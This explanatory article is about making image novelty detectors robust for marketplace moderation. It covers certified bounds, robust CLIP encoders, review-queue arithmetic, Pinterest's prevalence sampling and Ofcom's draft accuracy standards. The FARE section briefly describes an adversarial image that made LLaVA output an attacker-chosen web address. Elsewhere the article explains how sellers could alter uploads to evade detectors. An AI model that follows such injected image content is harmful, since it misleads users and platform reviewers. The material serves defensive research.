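Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, P(y) can't exceed p + (1 − p) / K. Suppose the marketplace has six categories and interval bound propagation proves that p stays below 0.4 for every slightly altered version of the tin photograph. Then the probability of "cosmetics" can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6 / 6, or 50%.

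ProoD kept the classifier's accuracy, which was 95.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.9% for outlier exposure. In a test with larger pictures, the familiar content was nine groups of animals from ImageNet and the unfamiliar content included cars. AUROC was 99.9% on unaltered cars and at least 65.7% after any alteration of up to 0.01.

That guarantee no longer holds once the platform sets a threshold. The discriminator lowers the probabilities for familiar images too, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to accept some with low confidence. The detection rates at 5% false flags show this effect, as well as how the discriminator could perform as a separate detector.

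| Unfamiliar images | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, after attack | Discriminator alone, unaltered | Discriminator alone, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 81.5% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| Aircraft | 99.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| Cars | 100.0% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 36.3% |

Meinke and colleagues write that no current method can give useful guarantees at this threshold. Their own discriminator does so on these three collections, but it can't classify anything and catches fewer than half of the unaltered images. A platform could run it alongside a better detector and flag an upload if either score is high. But if each falsely flags 5% of familiar uploads, the two together could falsely flag up to 10%.

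Even the 32% to 36% may not carry over to new products. The discriminator's outliers were all the other ImageNet categories, which include cars, aircraft and a few flowers. The proof holds for any attacker who stays within the limit, even one who knows everything about the defence. However, how low the proven value is for a new product depends on whether the outliers resembled that product.

A certificate also applies to the original image. The platform receives only the altered one, so it can't use the certificate to clear a particular upload. It can only estimate how often the detector will withstand alterations to images like those in the test.

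### Sturdier encoders for CLIP

MCM and NegLabel rely on CLIP's image encoder, so a sturdier encoder could protect both without changes to their labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, propose FARE, which trains the encoder so that altering an image barely changes its vector. For each training image x, it minimises

max_z ‖φ(z) − φ_CLIP(x)‖²

where z is an altered version within the limit, φ is the new encoder and φ_CLIP is the original one. The target is the original encoder's vector for the unaltered image, so existing text vectors should still fit. The training needs no labels and takes about 0.2% of the computation that CLIP's original training took.

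An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered images with ImageNet category names. According to Schlarmann and colleagues, this can heavily distort how the encoder handles other categories. That would be a serious problem for NegLabel because its negative labels are far from the expected categories.

The researchers tested the encoders inside LLaVA, the model that ANTS uses to describe unfamiliar uploads. The scores below are averages over two captioning and two question-answering tests, and are not percentages.

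| Image encoder | Unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE recovers a large part of the lost performance, but when the changes reach 4/255, even the more robust version scores less than half of what it scores on unaltered images. In one example, an altered street photograph made LLaVA with the original encoder produce a web address chosen by the attacker. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA described a busy street. A detector like ANTS could benefit from FARE, because an attacker who controls LLaVA's description also influences the detector's negative labels.

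These are tests of description and question answering, and Schlarmann and colleagues also cover classification. A novelty score may be more sensitive to small errors in the vectors. They prove that replacing the encoder changes the cosine similarity between an image and a text by at most

2 × ‖φ(x) − φ_CLIP(x)‖ / L

where L is the length of the longer of the two image vectors. If L is 10 and the new vector lies 0.5 away from the old one, a similarity could change by up to 0.1. In the earlier scooter example, only 0.05 separated "scooter" from "bicycle". To guarantee that the two labels keep their order, the vectors would have to lie less than 0.125 apart. Actual changes are usually smaller than this worst case, but a platform should still measure how many unaltered new products its detector misses after the swap, and set a new threshold.

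Training CLIP's text encoder in a similar way would not help MCM or NegLabel much, because the operator rather than the uploader writes the labels. It might help a detector like WOOD, which also processes the seller's description.

### A separate check for alteration

Novelty detectors are poor at detecting altered images. In one test in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, the researchers altered familiar images by up to 1/255 to make the classifier choose a wrong label. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar content, nine detectors flagged only 4.0% to 13.0% of the altered images, at a threshold that flags 5% of unaltered familiar images. The researchers consider it correct to leave such images unflagged, since a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign.

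The marketplace could therefore keep two flags, one for unfamiliar content and one for signs of alteration. An altered photograph of the tin would have to avoid both. The second flag would also help a reviewer judge intent, because a new product is usually innocent, while calculated pixel changes suggest that someone was trying to get past the system.

A separate check gives an informed attacker only one more score to account for when altering an upload. TriScore's three signals gave little protection once the attacker accounted for all of them. A separate check should be more useful against sellers who can't inspect the platform's defences, though it becomes less useful if its details leak.

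### Changes larger than the pixel limit

All these defences assume a limit on how much each pixel value changes, usually between 1/255 and 8/255. Common changes to a photograph go well beyond that. For example, if the camera moves slightly while photographing a white tin on a dark table, pixels along the tin's edge can change from almost white to almost black, a difference of more than 200/255.

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM on larger, ordinary changes to images. They applied 15 types of corruption to each unfamiliar image at five strengths, then kept the version that the detector scored as most familiar. The detection rate fell from 98.3% to 74.7% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar content, and from 67.7% to about 7% with CIFAR-100. The same CIFAR-100 model had caught 61.3% of the images in their pixel attack. The corruption test requires only the detector's scores, not access to its workings.

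A familiar style or setting can mislead the detector even when the photograph is unaltered. If the tin stands among pots of face cream and the detector rates the original picture as familiar, a certificate only limits how much small changes could raise that familiarity score. A more robust encoder trained with FARE also preserves the mistake, because FARE trains it to reproduce CLIP's vector for the unaltered image. If that vector fits "cosmetics" best, the new one should too.

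## Running novelty flags in a review queue

Novel uploads are rare, so the familiar ones that a detector flags by mistake can easily outnumber them. Reviewers then spend most of their time on ordinary listings, such as sofas. Whether the flags are worth that time depends on how the marketplace uses them and whether it also checks some of the uploads the detector accepts.

### A million uploads

Suppose the marketplace receives a million uploads, and 1% of them, or 10,000, are novel. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 familiar uploads, it sends 49,500 of them to the queue. If it also catches 39.02% of the novel uploads, as ANTS did with near-OOD images in the OpenOOD benchmark, it correctly flags 3,902, and only 7.3% of the queue is novel. At 84.62%, the ANTS rate for far-OOD images, it correctly flags 8,462, and 14.6% of the queue is novel.

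If π is the share of uploads that are novel, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the novel share of the queue is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Reviewers would need 445 hours to check the 53,402 flags in the near-OOD case at 30 seconds each. A stricter threshold would reduce this work but also lower the detection rate. The benchmark detection rates apply only at 5% false flags, so for 1% false flags the table uses an assumed rate of half the benchmark rate.

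| Novel content | False flags | Detection rate | Familiar uploads flagged | Novel uploads flagged | Novel share of queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD | 5% | 39.02% | 49,500 | 3,902 | 7.3% |
| Near-OOD | 1% | 19.51% (assumed) | 9,900 | 1,951 | 16.5% |
| Far-OOD | 5% | 84.62% | 49,500 | 8,462 | 14.6% |
| Far-OOD | 1% | 42.31% (assumed) | 9,900 | 4,231 | 29.9% |

In the near-OOD case, the stricter threshold cuts the work to 99 hours but raises the number of missed novel uploads from 6,098 to 8,049. The true loss of detections could be smaller or larger than half. A stricter threshold can't raise the detection rate, so at 1% false flags, novel uploads can make up at most 28.3% of the queue for near-OOD content and 46.1% for far-OOD content, with familiar uploads filling the rest.

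The calculation assumes that benchmark rates carry over to the marketplace, that nobody alters images to evade the detector, and that familiar uploads resemble those used to set the threshold. A run of blurred phone pictures could push false flags well above 5%. The 1% share of novel uploads is also invented. If only 0.1% of uploads were novel, the novel share of the near-OOD queue at 5% false flags would drop to 0.8%. A single kind of harm can be even rarer. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of prompts users sent to OpenAI's models, and hateful content with threats in 0.017%.

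Only some novel uploads break a rule. If one in ten does, and the detector catches these as often as the harmless ones, about 390 of the 53,402 flagged uploads are both novel and forbidden. A reviewer would then open about 137 flagged uploads, on average, to find one. With uploads chosen at random, it would take about 1,000, or roughly seven times as many.

### Ranking and grouping

The marketplace could use novelty scores to decide what reviewers see first. If they have time for 10,000 reviews, they start with the highest scores and stop after 10,000. A wrong flag then takes up one review and pushes something else down the queue, perhaps a listing that a buyer has reported, but the seller doesn't notice. The marketplace can limit the damage by reserving a fixed share of reviewers' time for user reports.

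Ranking by novelty alone has a further drawback, because several detectors rated drawings of familiar objects as more novel than photographs of new ones. Multiplying the novelty score by the number of views would prioritize widely seen uploads, but it would also move a nicotine pouch listing with 20 interested viewers to the back of the queue.

Software can also group flagged images with similar CLIP vectors, so that one decision covers many uploads. This saves time on most wrong flags, since a reviewer can clear 300 cactus photos at once. However, a wrong decision then affects the whole group. Suppose a group of 300 listings contains 285 for tins of nicotine pouches and 15 for tins of mints. A reviewer who opens ten at random has a 59% chance of seeing no mints, and might then remove all 300.

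Groups can be much more mixed than that. When Wu and colleagues applied standard clustering methods to illicit promotional texts, one group combined hacking, counterfeit goods and fraud, and another combined surrogacy, gambling and pornography. Image vectors may behave differently, but a platform should check its groups before acting on them. It could approve uploads in bulk but review each one individually before removing it. A seller who made a listing resemble the cactuses would still get it approved with the group.

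### Choosing examples to label

Reviewers' decisions can become training data for the classifier. Active learning means labelling the examples a model is likely to learn most from, rather than whatever arrives. OpenAI's 2022 text moderation system is an early example.

Markov and colleagues describe using their current model to score a large random sample of real user text. They then chose some texts for labelling at random, some from those that scored high for a kind of harm, and some from those that scored near 0.5, where the model was least certain. They also adjusted the mixture so that the largest sources of text did not crowd out the others.

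In an experiment with three rounds, the researchers selected about 2,000 texts per round from 500,000. About 40% of the texts they selected with this strategy contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of those selected purely at random. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or 37 and about two texts in a batch of 2,000. The model improved more in every category than with random selection.

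High and uncertain scores both depend on categories the model already has. A classifier that labels the tin of pouches as cosmetics with 90% probability gives it neither a high violation score nor an uncertain one, so only the random part of such a selection could include the tin. A novelty score could be a fourth way to choose examples. Markov and colleagues did not test one, and they left out methods that select for variety because of the computation required.

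Wrong flags do little harm here, because labelling a potted cactus costs a little money and gives the classifier an example of a harmless product. The larger risk is a lopsided training set. An earlier version of OpenAI's model classed the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training texts that contained it were labelled as undesired. Similarly, if nearly every tin in the marketplace's training data holds nicotine pouches, the classifier may learn to treat all tins as forbidden. Reviewers should therefore label harmless tins as well.

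### Delaying wide distribution

A platform can also keep a flagged upload out of recommendations until someone has reviewed it. In June 2025, Ofcom's *Pushing platforms to go further* proposed this for material that shows signs it might be illegal. Unfamiliarity alone is a weak sign of illegality, since fewer than one in 100 flagged uploads in the near-OOD example are both novel and forbidden.

A wrong flag now makes the uploader wait for review. A few hours' delay may not matter to someone selling a sofa, but it matters a lot to someone posting photographs of a sudden disaster, which are likely to look unfamiliar. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* argues that even a small number of false positives can interfere disproportionately with lawful speech. The article is about automated moderation in general, but the same objection applies to delays based on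 novelty.

The marketplace could reduce the harm by letting flagged uploads circulate normally until they reach, say, 1,000 views, and reviewing them only then. If 2% of flagged uploads reached that number, reviewers would have 1,068 to check instead of 53,402, and most honest sellers would never notice the limit. This works for harms that depend on a large audience, but not for a harmful listing that needs only one buyer.

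Labelling is therefore the safest use for an unreliable novelty flag, and delaying uploads requires the most accurate flag. A wrong flag used for ranking mainly wastes reviewers' time. With grouping, the risk comes from the decision made after the flag.

### Checking what the detector accepts

Reviewers can learn from flagged uploads how many flags are correct, but not how many novel uploads the detector missed. User reports reveal only a few of the misses, so estimating the miss rate requires reviewing a random sample of uploads the detector didn't flag, each with a known chance of selection.

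In the near-OOD example, the detector accepts 946,598 uploads, of which 6,098, or 0.64%, are novel. Reviewers who check 1,000 accepted uploads at random should find about six novel ones. From six, they would estimate a detection rate of about 41%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 65%. A sample of 10,000 would narrow the interval to about 34% to 46%, but would take 83 hours to review.

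An uploader can't avoid random sampling by changing a listing's novelty score, because the sampling doesn't use it. If reviewers check a random 1% of all uploads, a single listing has a 99% chance of escaping review, but a seller with 500 listings has a 99.3% chance that reviewers see at least one. Random sampling can catch listings the detector misses, but the seller could still fool the reviewer, for example with an accurate photograph of a plain tin and the title "face cream".

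Measuring how common very rare content is takes a very large sample. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company can estimate only an upper limit for types of violation that few people view. If reviewers check 10,000 uploads and find no nicotine pouches, they can be 95% confident that pouches make up less than about 0.03% of uploads. There could still be up to about 300 listings in a million uploads.

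### How Pinterest samples what people view

Pinterest uses daily random sampling to measure how much harmful content people see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company's staff, defines prevalence as the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. Items with more views therefore count more.

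A plain random sample would contain few violations, so Pinterest gives some items a higher chance of selection. In its usual set-up, each item gets the weight

w = C × (s + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the company's moderation models, and ε is a small positive number that keeps every viewed item in the draw. An item with no risk score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median, so new content isn't left out. The chance p of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate of prevalence then corrects for the unequal chances:

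prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

Here the sums run over the sampled items, and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

If two items have 1,000 views each and risk scores of 0.90 and 0.01, the first is about 90 times as likely to enter the sample, ignoring the tiny ε, but counts one-ninetieth as much when it does. An uploader who lowers an item's score from 0.90 to 0.01 therefore makes Pinterest 90 times less likely to sample it, but the item can still be drawn, and it then counts 90 times as much. This evasion makes the estimate noisier, but not too low on average.

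Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that became worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the confidence interval became 27% wider when the score was moderately degraded and 63% wider when it was severely degraded. The simulation did not include uploaders who deliberately lower their scores. A platform that expects such uploaders should draw part of its sample without using the score.

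In three policy areas at Pinterest, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6.0 to 11.4 times compared with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each area, the company could typically detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. The actual prevalence levels are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

A multimodal language model assigns the labels, and people check a random part of them. When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can distort the result. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the model finds 90% of violations and wrongly labels 0.1% of other content as violations. It would report a prevalence of 0.19%, almost twice the true value. If human checks have measured both error rates, software can correct this:

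true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In this example, that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which brings the figure back to 0.1%.

Prevalence measures only violations of a written policy, so the pouches would not count under rules that mention only tobacco. The labelling instructions would need another answer for novel content, such as "unfamiliar and not covered by a rule".

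### Other ways to find new harms

Pinterest's experts also look for new threats in the daily samples. When widely viewed items labelled as violations keep appearing on consecutive days, the experts decide whether each one reveals an unclear policy, an emerging threat or a mistake by the model. An item gets this review only if it resembles a known violation closely enough to be labelled as one.

Analysts who follow trends can start outside the platform, with news reports, sellers' forums or other services. They might learn that thieves are sharing photographs of locked bicycles, which no novelty score would reveal. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research on drug dealers who attract customers on video platforms and then direct them to encrypted messaging apps. A detector that scores one image at a time cannot follow this movement between services as an analyst can. Wu and colleagues say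 that having experts update a list of categories is slow and hard to scale. This is plausible, but they did not compare their system with a team of analysts.

In that system, from March 2026, a language model names the illicit activities in promotional texts. When the prompt listed known categories and allowed new ones, the model produced 197 different names, which led to two new categories, compared with 2,909 names and eight new categories without the list. With the list, the model apparently fits new offences into old categories, so a platform looking for new harms is better off without it, even though there will be more names to sort through.

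The eight categories are evidence that a language model can describe offences missing from a list, but they don't show how many such offences it overlooked. Because the prompt asks the model to name the illicit activity in a text, the model might name one even when the text is harmless. In a separate test that only involved telling illicit Twitter posts from harmless ones, the model found 92.4% of the illicit posts, but 31.3% of the posts it flagged were harmless. People would have to check its suggestions before turning them into rules.

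A system of this kind could suggest a new category from the listing title "nicotine pouches", even if the image detector had accepted the tin as cosmetics. It would learn little from the title "small round tin, unopened". An analyst who had read about the product elsewhere could recognise both listings.

Once someone has named the new harm, marketplace staff can find it without a novelty detector. They can compare a label such as "a tin of nicotine pouches" with the stored vectors of existing listings and review the closest matches.

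### Ofcom's accuracy standards

In the UK, Ofcom can issue a technology notice requiring a provider to use accredited software against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse. In May 2026, Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology, Annex 10* (2026) set out draft minimum standards for that software. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September.

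The draft describes an audit of evidence supplied by the developer. Assessors give each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or no points. They score each objective as a percentage of the maximum points. The software needs at least 80% for its performance metrics, 40% for every other objective, 60% for each of four broader areas (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability), and 60% overall.

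If the objective on performance metrics had five questions, four full marks and one answer with limitations would give 21 points out of 25, a score of 84, which is a pass. Three full marks and two answers with limitations would give a score of 68, which is a fail. These scores measure the quality of the evidence, so a score of 80 doesn't mean the software is right 80% of the time.

The draft sets no maximum false positive rate, but developers must measure the rate and show that the software is suitable for its intended use. Ofcom defines this rate as the share of negative cases that the software wrongly flags, which differs from FPR95. By this definition, the detector in the near-OOD example has a false positive rate of only 5%, although 92.7% of its flags are wrong. An assessor would also need to know how rare the target content is.

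Where possible, developers must compare the software's output with expert human judgement during testing, especially in complex cases. Assessors may excuse developers who built the software without access to the relevant data. The requirement covers testing and doesn't set how many flags people must review once a service uses the software.

Under the draft, software should also withstand a wide range of adversarial attacks, but it needs to score only 40 on this objective. With four questions, one full mark and three answers with notable limitations would be enough, provided that the overall robustness score reached 60. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. An audit may therefore rely heavily on attacks that developers chose themselves. This is a serious weakness, because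 a detector can do well against its developers' attack and fail against a better one, as ATOM did.

### New duties for previously unknown material

In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that some services should assess whether automated tools could find previously undetected child sexual abuse material, and use them where available and effective. On 16 November 2026, it announced that some services would have to use such tools. LBC's *Users who generate, upload or share child sexual abuse material* reports that the duty covers all file-sharing services and the largest social media platforms, among others. Ofcom expects it to take effect from early 2027, subject to parliamentary approval, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* (2026).

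A classifier trained on the category is the natural tool for this material. A general novelty detector would be a poor substitute, because most of what it flags is harmless. The same package requires services to ban users who generate, upload or share such material. If a service treated a flag as proof, an innocent person could lose their account and face a terrible accusation.

Ofcom also plans to consult in 2027 on directing certain services to use particular technologies that it considers effective, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.
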